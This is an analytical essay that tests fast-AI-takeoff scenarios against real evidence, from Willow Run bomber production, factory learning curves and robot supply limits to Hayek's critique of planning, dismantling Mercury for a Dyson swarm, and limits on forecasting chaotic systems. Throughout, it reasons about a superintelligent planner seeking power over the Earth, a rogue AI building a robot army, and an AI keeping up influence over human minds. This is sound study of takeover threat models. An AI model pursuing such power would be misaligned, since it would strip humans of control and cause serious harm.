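The most famous wartime start-up was at Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, sketched the plan for the plant in one night. In his own account, reprinted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, he compares a Ford V-8 car and a Liberator to a garage and a skyscraper, but he thought the same principles applied to mass-producing both. He planned to divide the plane into units, give each its own production layout, and deliver the finished units in sequence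 to a final assembly line. He promised a bomber an hour, which established aircraft makers thought was preposterous.

| Date | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
| October 1941 | Ford gets permission to build complete bombers as well as components |
| Summer 1942 | Production begins |
| 1942, whole year | 56 complete bombers |
| January 1943 | 37 bombers |
| April 1944 | 453 bombers in 468 working hours |

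In April 1944 Willow Run finished a bomber about every 62 minutes, so Sorensen had been right. At that rate, the plant would have matched its entire 1942 output in just over three days. The April 1944 figure comes from *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, the Henry Ford museum's history of the plant, and the output for 1942 and January 1943 comes from SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*.

Sorensen's case is good evidence for what thinking can do, since he came from the car industry and worked out in a night how to build bombers on an unheard-of scale. Reaching his target took three years from the ground-breaking, and some of that time went into tooling. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 men and women worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the most important tools. Ford needed more than 30,000 metal dies to stamp out the bomber's 1,225,000 parts, which was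 as much work as eight or nine changes of car model.

The design also kept changing. Ford's methods depended on building the same plane repeatedly, and as The Henry Ford explains, every modification the government ordered required a slow, expensive update to the assembly line. Critics started calling the plant "Will it Run". Many of these changes reflected things nobody had known in 1941. For instance, crews found that German fighters often attacked the Liberator head-on, where it had few guns, so later versions had a gun turret in the nose. The air force eventually made the latest changes at separate modification centres after planes had left the factory, which let the assembly lines build a more stable design. Ford also had to recruit and train more than 42,000 workers in an area with far too little housing for them.

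AI 2027 divides three years by five, which gives just over seven months. The scenario allows about that long between the creation of the zones in 2028 and the production of a million robots a month.

The wartime record also supports fast growth in some ways. American factories built fewer than 3,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, roughly doubling output every year for five years. Human managers achieved this with paper records and telephones. Total output grew very fast even though individual plants, such as Willow Run, started slowly, because the government paid for many plants at once and drew workers and materials from the rest of the economy. AI 2027's robot economy would also draw on the human economy at first, but it couldn't rely on this once it had outgrown the human economy.

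### What a car plant learns in eight weeks

The evidence from an ordinary car plant is more encouraging. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied how a major car maker's assembly plant learned to make cars with fewer defects after production started. They used detailed records from the plant, including data on hundreds of separate processes along the line.

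Eight weeks after the first shift began, the average number of defects per car had fallen by more than 80 per cent, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Over the rest of the period the first shift's defect rate fell by only another 10 per cent. A line that began with 100 defects per batch would have had fewer than 20 after eight weeks and about 18 at the end. The figures leave out the first few weeks, when workers built a small number of prototypes to train and to find major problems, so the full start-up took longer than eight weeks and probably removed even more faults.

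A second shift joined seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week, and they didn't start with a high defect rate. If the knowledge had mostly stayed with the first workers, the newcomers should have repeated many of their mistakes. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge came through the plant's workers but didn't stay with them. For example, a worker might notice that a door seal kept slipping, and an engineer would then change the clamp. Everyone who used the new clamp afterwards would benefit, even if they had never seen a seal slip.

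Knowledge built into clamps, software and procedures is easy to copy, so an AI that runs many factories wouldn't have to repeat the first plant's experience at the hundredth. But someone still had to run the line to find the slipping seal. The study also concerns an experienced car maker building a type of product that it and its suppliers understood. Eight weeks may be typical for a factory like that, but Willow Run needed almost two years to get from its first production to its peak.

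### How much of a learning curve is learning?

The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright described the general pattern in 1936. He found that the labour needed to build an airframe fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, it is:

hours for the nth plane = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the number of hours the first plane takes, and b measures how fast the hours fall. A drop of 20 per cent per doubling means b is about 0.32. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the hundredth about 23,000 and the thousandth about 11,000. Later researchers found similar curves for ships, trucks, semiconductors and many other products, and for defects and waste as well as cost.

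Suppose an AI learns ten times as much from each plane as people do. Its hundredth plane then takes as few hours as the human managers' thousandth, and each of its planes takes a bit less than half the hours of their corresponding plane. That is a big advantage, but it doesn't grow, because the AI's hours also fall by 20 per cent each time the number of planes built doubles. The AI also still has to build a hundred planes to match the speed of the human managers' thousandth.

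The formula describes what happens as output accumulates but doesn't explain why. The standard example of learning by doing was the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built by the thousand during the war. Labour per ship fell steeply. Economists attributed this to experience because they thought the design was fixed and the yards hardly changed, but better investment records later showed that the yards had kept adding equipment, which alone could account for a substantial part of the rise in output per worker. If a yard buys a new crane after every ten ships, its number of cranes rises with the number of ships it has built, and the cranes' effect will look like an effect of experience in a statistical study that leaves them out.

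The ships also varied in quality, and some of the apparent learning came from doing worse work. Managers paid workers extra for speed and supervised them poorly, and defective welds contributed to fractures in more than a tenth of the ships.

An AI planner could speed up a new factory more if investment explains most of the curve, because it can buy cranes on the first day if it has the money, whereas experience takes time to accumulate. At the car plant, defects fell too fast for major investment to explain most of the drop, which suggests that learning still accounts for much of the improvement, at least in quality. But the balance between investment and learning probably differs between industries, and forecasts that simply extend a learning curve don't separate the two.

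### Gearboxes and chips

Robot makers are very early in their own scale-up. On average, production across all kinds of robots doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Production can't grow much faster than the current trend until new factories open. Most components are plentiful enough, except high-precision reducers, the compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Their supply limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output.

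AI 2027's economy would make a million robots a month, 24 times the rate that limit allows for humanoids. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario also counts other kinds of robot, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. A designer might also find a joint that works with a cheaper gearbox. Otherwise the planner would have to start up gearbox factories before its robot factories could run at full speed, and both kinds of factory would take time to get working properly.

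A recent chip factory shows how local problems can delay a company that already has the general knowledge. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant began volume production at the end of 2024, more than three years after construction started, and TSMC reported that the share of working chips was comparable to that of its plants at home. An AI with a phone link to every installer might have made up for some of the missing skill.

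Some sceptics think the whole process would take much longer than AI 2027 suggests. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. A robot economy that started at a million robots a month and doubled its output every year would build its first 100 million in less than three years and its first billion in about six. Part of the difference is that the sceptic counts the time needed for regulatory approvals, which AI 2027's governments waive. The sceptic also points to Waymo, whose self-driving technology basically works but will still need years to expand to most taxis.

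### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Economists have argued for almost a century about the kind of knowledge TSMC's technicians had. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that an economy relies heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people. One person knows of a machine that stands idle on some days, and another knows of surplus stock in a warehouse. Hayek mentions the shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise travel empty or half-empty. A ministry couldn't learn about those ships from statistics, because statisticians have to leave out the details that make a particular ship useful on a particular day.

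Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere use less tin without having to know why. A planner who abolished prices would have to collect the facts itself and send out instructions before those facts went out of date.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* applies this argument to superintelligence. The article argues that people who predict a takeover make the same mistake as the socialists Hayek criticised, by treating the economy as a giant chessboard on which the best thinker wins. A lot of valuable knowledge is in people's heads and in private databases. Knowledge also can't be moved between tasks the way computing power can. For example, being an expert on French literature doesn't make someone better at designing rockets.

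One reader replied that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics, and only has far more possible moves. But a chess program can see the whole board, unlike a planner in the real world. The same reader mentioned StarCraft, a video game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. AI has learned to play it better than almost all humans, so missing information isn't a complete barrier. However, a factory planner, like the developers of self-driving cars, can't learn from harmless practice games.

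An older objection to planning, made by the economist Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, was that a planner would have to solve millions of equations, and the answers would be obsolete by the time they were ready. In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange suggested that a computer could solve them in less than a second. That was too optimistic at the time, but better computers have since made the objection much weaker.

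Suppose, as a rough example, that a computer needs a thousandth of a second to balance an economy with 400 industries, and that the work grows with the cube of the number of products. With ten million products, it would need about 500 years. But most products require only a few others, and methods that use this fact take time roughly proportional to the number of products. They might do the same job in about 25 seconds per attempt. Choosing the best plan is harder than balancing a given one, but a superintelligence with the other abilities described in the takeoff literature would be very unlikely to fail at it.

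The dispute is therefore about the facts that go into the calculation, and AI might help gather them more than Hayek could have foreseen. Ships now broadcast their positions, warehouses scan what comes in, and machines record their own temperatures. A language model can read a foreman's notes or just ask him. In 1945 no ministry could telephone a million foremen and remember every answer, but AI 2027's planner does roughly that. Large retailers already manage huge flows of goods without using prices between their own warehouses. The car plant also counts in AI's favour, because so much of what its workers learned ended up in equipment and systems.

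Hayek also answered this in a 1968 lecture, where he described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. If he was right, a planner can't collect some of the facts it wants because they don't exist yet. For example, a tracking device shows where a haulier's spare lorry is, but not whether the driver would work on a Sunday for double pay. The driver may not know either until somebody makes the offer.

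People also have reasons to withhold what they know. Soviet managers hid spare capacity from their planners because admitting to it would have raised their target for the next year. Understanding AI argues that armed forces and weapons makers would be unlikely to share their knowledge with a rogue AI that wanted to build a robot army.

AI 2027 is less vulnerable to Hayek's argument than most scenarios. Factory owners expect huge profits and are eager to work with OpenBrain, and the zones buy what they need from the surrounding economy, so they can still use its prices. The argument would be stronger once the robot economy had outgrown its human suppliers, except where its own factories reported what they needed.

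### What seven months would have to cover

In early 2028 OpenBrain's planner would have about seven months to do what took Ford three years. If it spent five months converting buildings and installing machines, it would have about two left to get the line working. Two months would be enough if the start-up went like the car plant's, where most of the improvement came within eight weeks. If it went like Willow Run's, which took almost two years after production began, the planner would have to learn about ten times as fast as Ford did.

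Better design would prevent some of the problems. The Liberator's original landing gear had a pivot made of half a dozen pieces of steel, two large tubes and some flat plates. Nearly a hundred welds held it together, and inspectors had to X-ray every one. As the Ann Arbor District Library describes, Ford's engineers replaced it with three large castings, leaving almost no welds to go wrong.

Like Drexler, Nick Bostrom expects a smart designer of molecular machines to avoid much trial and error by picking a structure that is "more robust to uncertainty", as he told Understanding AI. Human engineers already do this, as the landing gear shows, and a superintelligence should do it more often. It would also save most of the months that 900 people spent designing tools, but somebody would still have to make the tools.

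Other delays come from facts that people could easily measure but haven't. If a line depends on a thousand deliveries a day, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving on time, they all arrive on time on only 37 per cent of days. A planner that tracks every lorry can move a late part by air or reorder the day's work, and a few days' stock of each part would prevent most stoppages even without tracking. Floors that can't bear the weight of a new press and drawings that don't match the building also cause such delays. A survey with cameras and scanners would find most of these problems within days, before anyone installed anything.

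A single test can settle some disputes that seem to require experience. Aircraft makers used soft metal dies because they thought these were gentler on aluminium, and Ford's switch to hard steel was its most controversial decision at Willow Run. The steel dies proved safe, more precise and longer-lasting. A planner could learn most of this by stamping a few hundred panels and examining them, without starting up the whole factory.

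Rare faults are different because finding them depends on how many robots are built. If a fault affects one robot in 10,000, a hundred prototypes have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. In the first 100,000 robots, about ten will have it. Good theory can suggest where to look, and a planner that examines every failure closely may need only one case where people would need twenty. But somebody still has to build enough robots for that case to occur.

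Finding out how parts wear takes time as well as a large number of robots. A gearbox that fails after 5,000 hours won't fail until it has run day and night for almost seven months, about as long as the whole conversion is supposed to take. Engineers can speed up the test by running the gearbox hotter or under a heavier load, but for a new material they first have to learn how failure under those conditions relates to failure in normal use. The planner could avoid the wait by using gearboxes that people have already run for years. AI 2027 instead has Agent-5 build factories to designs that are generations ahead of existing ones. A planner that did the same with its robots could have millions of them at work before the first gearbox wore out.

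## Taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors

If energy use on Earth doubled every year from today's level, after about 13 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Many forecasts of a fast takeoff therefore continue in space, often with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The best-known estimate of how quickly someone could build one is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which proposes taking the planet Mercury apart for materials and calculates that this would take 31 years and 85 days.

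"Eternity in Six Hours" is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common. It argues that a civilisation could spread between galaxies quite easily, and its title refers to how long the swarm of solar collectors would have to run to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. People have since cited its estimate of how long it would take to dismantle Mercury in arguments about AI, where a few decades matter much more than they do for the Fermi paradox.

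### How the loop works

Machines dig up Mercury's surface and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which lets the machines launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg make these assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector becomes useful power.
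- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into refining it or is lost.
- Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules.
- Turning a batch of material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet is suitable material. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the weight of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

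Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels supply three gigawatts. A tenth of that power launches 33 kilograms of material a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Five years of launches provide enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors.

The swarm has to grow by a factor of 4 × 10^16 in about three decades, which takes 55 doublings of about seven months each. The five years is therefore not the doubling time, since a swarm that doubled every five years would grow less than a hundredfold in that period. The swarm can grow so fast because a finished collector takes less than three days to gather the energy to launch the material for another one, so many batches are in production at once.

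The published figure of 31 years is roughly right, since a simple recalculation from the listed assumptions gives about 35. The last material to leave Mercury would also need its five years of processing, so the swarm would be finished some time after the planet was gone.

The answer depends more on processing time than on efficiency. If a twelfth of the sunlight became useful power instead of a third, the same recalculation would add about 12 years. With one year of processing per batch, the machines would finish in about ten years, and with ten years per batch they would need more than 60. Armstrong and Sandberg defend their figure of five years on the grounds that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. That makes it a generous allowance for moving a collector into position, but the comparison is little help in estimating how long it takes to get a new kind of factory working.

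### What the planner already knows

Armstrong and Sandberg use what they call exploratory engineering, which means looking for techniques that are compatible with known physics and that people could plausibly develop. They say that compatibility with physics is much easier to check, and that estimating when, how and if anyone could build such machines is "a far more subtle task". They therefore assume that humans can eventually do anything nature does and can automate any task they can perform, and so expect self-replicating machines and AI to become available "over the next few millennia".

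The 31 years therefore start when the designs are finished and proven. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) is more explicit about how much work must come first. Shubov writes that nobody has built a self-replicating factory and that unforeseen difficulties may arise. He thinks designing just the part that shapes metal and assembles machines may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment. A million AI researchers working at ten times human speed could do 300,000 years of thinking in 11 days, but thinking faster wouldn't make the experiments run faster. Shubov proposes a simpler factory that people operate, with its most complicated parts imported from Earth.

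The planner also needs to know what Mercury is made of. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the planet as 70 per cent metal, mostly iron, but nearly all of the iron is in the core. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith 2021), an undergraduate paper, puts iron at about 1 per cent of the crust by weight, compared with 7 per cent for aluminium and 10 per cent for magnesium. The first collectors would therefore need a different design from the later ones, as Armstrong and Sandberg mention. They also worry about how to cool the core.

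Exponential growth would leave little time to learn how to mine Mercury's core, which is partly molten and would supply most of the material. With ten doublings left, the machines would have removed only about a thousandth of the planet, or roughly the outermost kilometre. They would reach the core less than two doublings before the end, which leaves little more than a year at the paper's pace. A planner could send a drill down earlier, but the core starts about 400 kilometres below the surface, and the deepest hole drilled on Earth is 12 kilometres deep.

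Mercury's surface is also hard on machines. According to Smith, temperatures range from 449 °C by day to −170 °C at night, and a day there lasts 176 Earth days. He prefers to build at Mars, partly because engineers have much more experience there. No spacecraft has made a soft landing on Mercury. Some parts have been tested on Earth. Shubov says General Electric ran a turbine on potassium vapour at 816 °C for 5,000 hours with negligible wear on the blades. That test lasted about seven months, much less than the five years a batch of collectors spends in production.

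The numbers of diggers, launchers and factories also have to grow in step. The calculation assumes they do, because the amount launched depends only on the available power. Most of the planet is launched in the last four years, so the launchers would have to go from 33 kilograms a second to an average of more than a trillion tonnes a second. Someone has to decide years ahead how many of each machine to build, and a shortage of any one of them would hold up the rest, as a shortage of machine tools does in Binder's model of the Earth's economy.

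### Heat and collisions

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes a heat problem that the 2013 calculation leaves out. Late in the disassembly, the swarm would send a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury, and the planet would have to radiate away whatever turned into heat. If all of the Sun's output became heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. By the essay's estimate, the machines would reach their heat limit about two decades into the project.

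It generously assumes that half of the energy, rather than a tenth, goes into lifting material. The times below come from its formula, with each surface temperature taken as the limit throughout.

| Highest surface temperature | What happens around that temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known materials melt | 53 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
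| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 850 years |
| 1,000 K | The ground stays solid | 13,600 years |

A superintelligence would notice this before it started, because the calculation needs only the paper's own numbers and a nineteenth-century formula. It would also look for a way round, and the simplest is to make the collectors lighter. If they weighed a hundredth as much, the machines could leave 99 per cent of Mercury in place, and the 850 years would shrink to about 14. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The planner would probably want to test whether such a film would stay flat for years in strong sunlight.

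Asteroids are another option, since they are cold and spread out, but the asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant reports rebuilding the 2013 model to test asteroids, the costs of refining, and different construction times. The participant now thinks that anyone is unlikely to dismantle Mercury, but suggests that a swarm may be easier to build than people thought. Nobody else can check the new model because the participant hasn't published it, partly out of worry that the result could be dangerous.

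Collisions could destroy the finished swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the collectors need careful coordination, but they don't consider this a major difficulty, because suitable orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. Lacki (2025) studied what happens when guidance fails in *Ground to Dust*. Each crash produces hundreds of fast fragments that can destroy more collectors. For a full swarm on random orbits at the Earth's distance from the Sun, he estimates that each collector would at first collide with another about once every two months, and that the resulting cascade could grind the swarm to dust within days.

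Random orbits are the worst case, and Lacki notes that sensible builders would avoid them. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a filled swarm on randomised orbits would destroy itself immediately if nobody controlled it. But *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that some arrangements of large reflectors stay in position without active control. It also suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes, so fewer of them cross.

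The danger of collisions grows with the swarm, which is a problem for a planner that learns by building. By Lacki's formula, a swarm that covers 1 per cent of the sky around the Sun goes a hundred times as long between collisions as a complete one, or about 16 years. A fault in the guidance system might therefore do little harm for decades and then destroy the finished swarm. If each collector covers a square kilometre, the finished swarm will have about 42 quadrillion of them. If one in a million loses control each year, the others will have to avoid 42 billion more strays every year. A planner could simulate much of this in advance, but it would need to know how often real collectors fail.

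### Forty-eight doublings

A simpler model than the paper's can illustrate how much testing could add. Suppose the project starts with a million tonnes of machinery on Mercury, and the total mass of machinery and collectors doubles at a steady rate. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, so using all of it takes about 48 doublings.

Suppose that after every thousandfold growth, or about ten doublings, the planner stops for three years to redesign and test its machines, perhaps because it has reached different rock or its launchers have begun to overheat one another. It would stop four times over the 48 doublings.

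| Doubling time | No stops | Four stops of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years | 16 years |
| 6 months | 24 years | 36 years |
| 2 years | 96 years | 108 years |

The stops add 12 years in every row, but they take up the largest share of the fastest planner's time. Cutting the machines' doubling time from six months to one shortens the project only from 36 years to 16, and 12 of those 16 years are spent testing. A sensible planner would avoid some of this delay by testing the next design at a small site while the main project kept growing. It would still have to stop for faults that appear only at full scale. A fault that slowed every generation of machines would delay the project far more than a fixed number of stops, as it does in a robot economy on Earth.

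The table also shows how much depends on the doubling time, which authors often just assume. Shubov counts about 50 doublings from a first factory to a civilisation with a Dyson swarm but doesn't say when they would happen. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) proposes shading the Earth with a giant structure built partly from the dwarf planet Ceres. It starts with drones that produce one tonne a year, assumes that their capacity doubles yearly, and concludes that 50 years would be enough. It gives no derivation for the yearly doubling, which is a much bigger uncertainty than the two or three extra years its own figures require.

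Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult a Dyson swarm would be to build. It praises the 2013 paper as a striking example of such work and calls for researchers to repeat the exercise with explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. It identifies only one public attempt, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. If the design worked as well on Mercury as on Earth, it would put a planner near the top row of the table.

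### Thirty years or three thousand

None of these delays matters much for the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg ask which galaxies could have sent probes to us over the past one to five billion years. Even if dismantling Mercury took a hundred times as long as they calculate, about 3,100 years, the delay would be negligible on that scale. They say the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop works. Even the heat limit in the 1,000 K row would hardly affect their conclusion.

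Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked a success, but the example also shows that exploratory engineering can be right about what is possible without predicting how many years of engine failures will come first.

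Those years would matter a great deal in a contest on Earth, because they would give a rival or a government time to respond. But a planner in such a contest wouldn't need the whole of Mercury. Humanity used energy at a rate of about 18.5 terawatts in 2019, and in the recalculated loop the collectors pass that level after just under 11 years. By then the swarm has been through only two rounds of processing, both with machines that nobody had tried on Mercury before. If each round took ten years instead of five, the collectors would pass the same level after about 21 years. With enough energy and materials, an economy on Earth that doubled every year would grow 2,000-fold in 11 years and two-million-fold in 21, so a planner that wanted power over the Earth quickly would have little reason to start with Mercury.

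## Forecasting the weather, markets and opponents

A planner that wants power over the Earth quickly has to work around the weather, buy things in markets and perhaps deal with governments that are trying to stop it. It would save a lot of time and money if it could predict all three. More intelligence improves most forecasts, but in some the errors grow so fast that even measurements a million times more accurate would extend the forecast by only weeks.

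### Why weather forecasts run out

Weather forecasters measure the atmosphere as it is now and calculate how it will change. Their measurements are always slightly wrong. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out very accurate ends up no better than a guess from the average weather for the season. The time this takes is the forecast horizon:

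T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

- T is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast is useful.
- δ is the error in the first measurements.
- Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate.
- λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If errors double every 1.5 days, their growth rate λ is about 0.46 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate cut the initial error δ to a thousandth. The error then takes about ten doublings to return to its old starting size, which adds about 15 days to the forecast horizon. Measurements a million times more accurate add about 20 doublings, or about 30 days. As Heninger and Johnson note, the horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks.

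The formula overestimates how far ahead we can forecast the real atmosphere, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error about a single gust can spread to a whole thundercloud within hours, while an error about the position of a large storm takes days to double. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first thousandfold improvement added eight days, the next four, the next two and so on, the total gain could never exceed 16 days. Such a limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks.

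AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that these models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Sceptics had doubted that this was possible, and one earlier estimate was that such a model would need about 10^30 years of weather records. As with protein folding, people underestimated how much a model could learn without doing the full calculation.

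The forecast horizon hasn't lengthened nearly as much. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a model that predicts large-scale pressure patterns usefully for about nine days. The AI models also lack the butterfly effect, since a tiny error in them grows at the same steady rate as a larger one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the accuracy and this flaw to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. The models learn how those motions usually affect large weather systems, but not how fast errors in those motions grow. When the researchers ran an existing model, Pangu-Weather, in steps of one hour instead of 24, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the useful horizon shrank from 9.3 days to two. Part of that drop may come from running the network 24 times as often, since each run adds error.

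*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week limit. Researchers adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until the forecasts stayed accurate for at least 33 days, which shows that such conditions exist, at least in the model. But the researchers were working in hindsight, and a real forecaster would have to find the right conditions before the weather happened. If their model also lacks the butterfly effect, it may make the task look easier than it is.

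### From pinball to people

Heninger and Johnson's essay introduces a longer investigation of chaos by AI Impacts. The investigation's simplest case, from *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), is a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius of two centimetres and stand five centimetres apart. A ball that hits a disk slightly off the expected point leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next disk the error is at least five times as large. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, and the ball may miss the disk.

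Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. A superintelligence that could place it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, could predict about 12.

Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to explain why nobody could measure a ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. That limit seems too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams, for which a rough calculation puts the quantum limit near 10^−17 metres. But even measuring ten million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten bounces.

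The evidence is much weaker for people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) goes through it from molecules to societies and admits that the answer is less clear than the investigators had hoped:

- **Neurons.** Single nerve cells and small networks can behave chaotically in experiments. In one network from a guinea pig, errors doubled every five to ten milliseconds. The same kinds of cell can also behave quite regularly.
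- **The retina.** If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds in the same way to every flash. As the flashes get faster, the pattern repeats only every two flashes, then every four, and above 15 a second it becomes chaotic.
- **The whole brain.** Electrical recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic. Researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise.
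- **Society.** Traffic can flow chaotically. There is some evidence of chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical of it, partly because traders would exploit any pattern they found until it disappeared.

To show that people are unpredictable in principle, one would have to show that chaos carries tiny errors all the way from atoms up to behaviour, with no level in between averaging them out. AI Impacts thinks this is likely for some part of the brain in some circumstances but hasn't demonstrated it. It still concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. It may well be impossible to predict every nerve impulse, but some behaviour is predictable without that. For example, an employer can predict that most of the staff will turn up on Monday.

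Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the limits of prediction depend on the subject and on the forecaster's methods. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call a field "high-validity" if it contains stable regularities that someone could learn. Firefighting has many, and long-range political forecasting has almost none. Poker and warfare have plenty of regularities but also a lot of chance, so the better side wins more often but not always.

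A field can also become more predictable as people learn more about it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. In a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They had no secret data and often no special expertise. Such a large gap between two groups of humans makes it hard to believe that people in general have reached the limit of how far ahead events can be predicted.

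### Steering instead of predicting

As Heninger himself explains, good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, rather than trying to predict a long series of bounces. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, objected that an idealised table with no player can't show where the limit of playing skill lies. This is a strong objection, and it applies to takeoff arguments too, because a planner that can steer a process doesn't need to predict it.

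Feedback control is the usual way to steer something unpredictable. The controller measures the system, compares it with the target, makes a small correction, and repeats. The horizon formula still applies, but T is now the longest the controller can wait between corrections. The lean of a broom balanced on someone's palm doubles about every fifth of a second. If the person can see a lean of a millimetre and recover from one of ten centimetres, T is about 1.3 seconds. By correcting more often than that, they can keep the broom up for an hour, even though they can't predict where it will be two seconds later.

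Sometimes a planner can remove the chaos altogether. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses a standard example of chaos, the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Shaking it fast enough makes it stand upright and stay there, without any measurement. The essay also points out that the argument from chaos seems to prove too much, since it would equally imply that humans can't plan. The important question is how many regularities are left for a better mind to find, and according to the essay there is no good reason to think there are only a few.

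Chaotic systems are hard to steer as well as to forecast. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson, one commenter called them "steerable" because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later. But choosing the right push requires the same precise measurements as a forecast. Another commenter replied that the controller must keep intervening, because a chaotic system soon drifts away once the controller loses contact with it. That commenter suggested that if an AI had to keep adjusting its influence over somebody's mind, a nature retreat might be enough to undo that influence.

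A planner can't steer a hurricane with today's machinery, but it can choose a plan that works in most kinds of weather (a robust plan) or give up a little in advance to limit the damage from one particular event (a hedge). A builder who orders concrete only when the five-day forecast is dry doesn't need a fifty-day forecast.

### Moving a hundred loads a day

Suppose a planner has to deliver 100 lorry loads a day to a building site. On any day each lorry has a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole day to a breakdown or a blocked road. The planner can't tell which lorries will be late.

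With exactly 100 lorries, all 100 loads arrive on fewer than one day in a hundred. With 111, at least 100 loads arrive on 99 per cent of days. An all-knowing planner could send extra loads ahead of each bad day, but it would still need about 106 lorries because it couldn't prevent the delays. A planner that doesn't know which lorries will be delayed therefore needs about five more. A larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spares, since independent delays average out. For 1,000 loads a day, about 70 extra lorries are enough.

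Spare lorries don't help if a storm closes the only road for three days. To keep working, the site needs 300 loads in stock, and collecting them delays the start of work by about three days. After the storm, the 111 lorries bring only five or six loads a day more than the site uses. Replacing the stock therefore takes almost eight weeks, and a second storm within that time would stop work.

The planner needs to know only how often delays happen, which is much easier than knowing when. Heninger and Johnson accept that the long-run averages of chaotic systems can often be predicted, but warn that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably. If the chance of delay doubled to 10 per cent, the 111 lorries would deliver everything on only a little more than half of days. The planner would notice within a week or so and order more lorries, but it would lose some time first.

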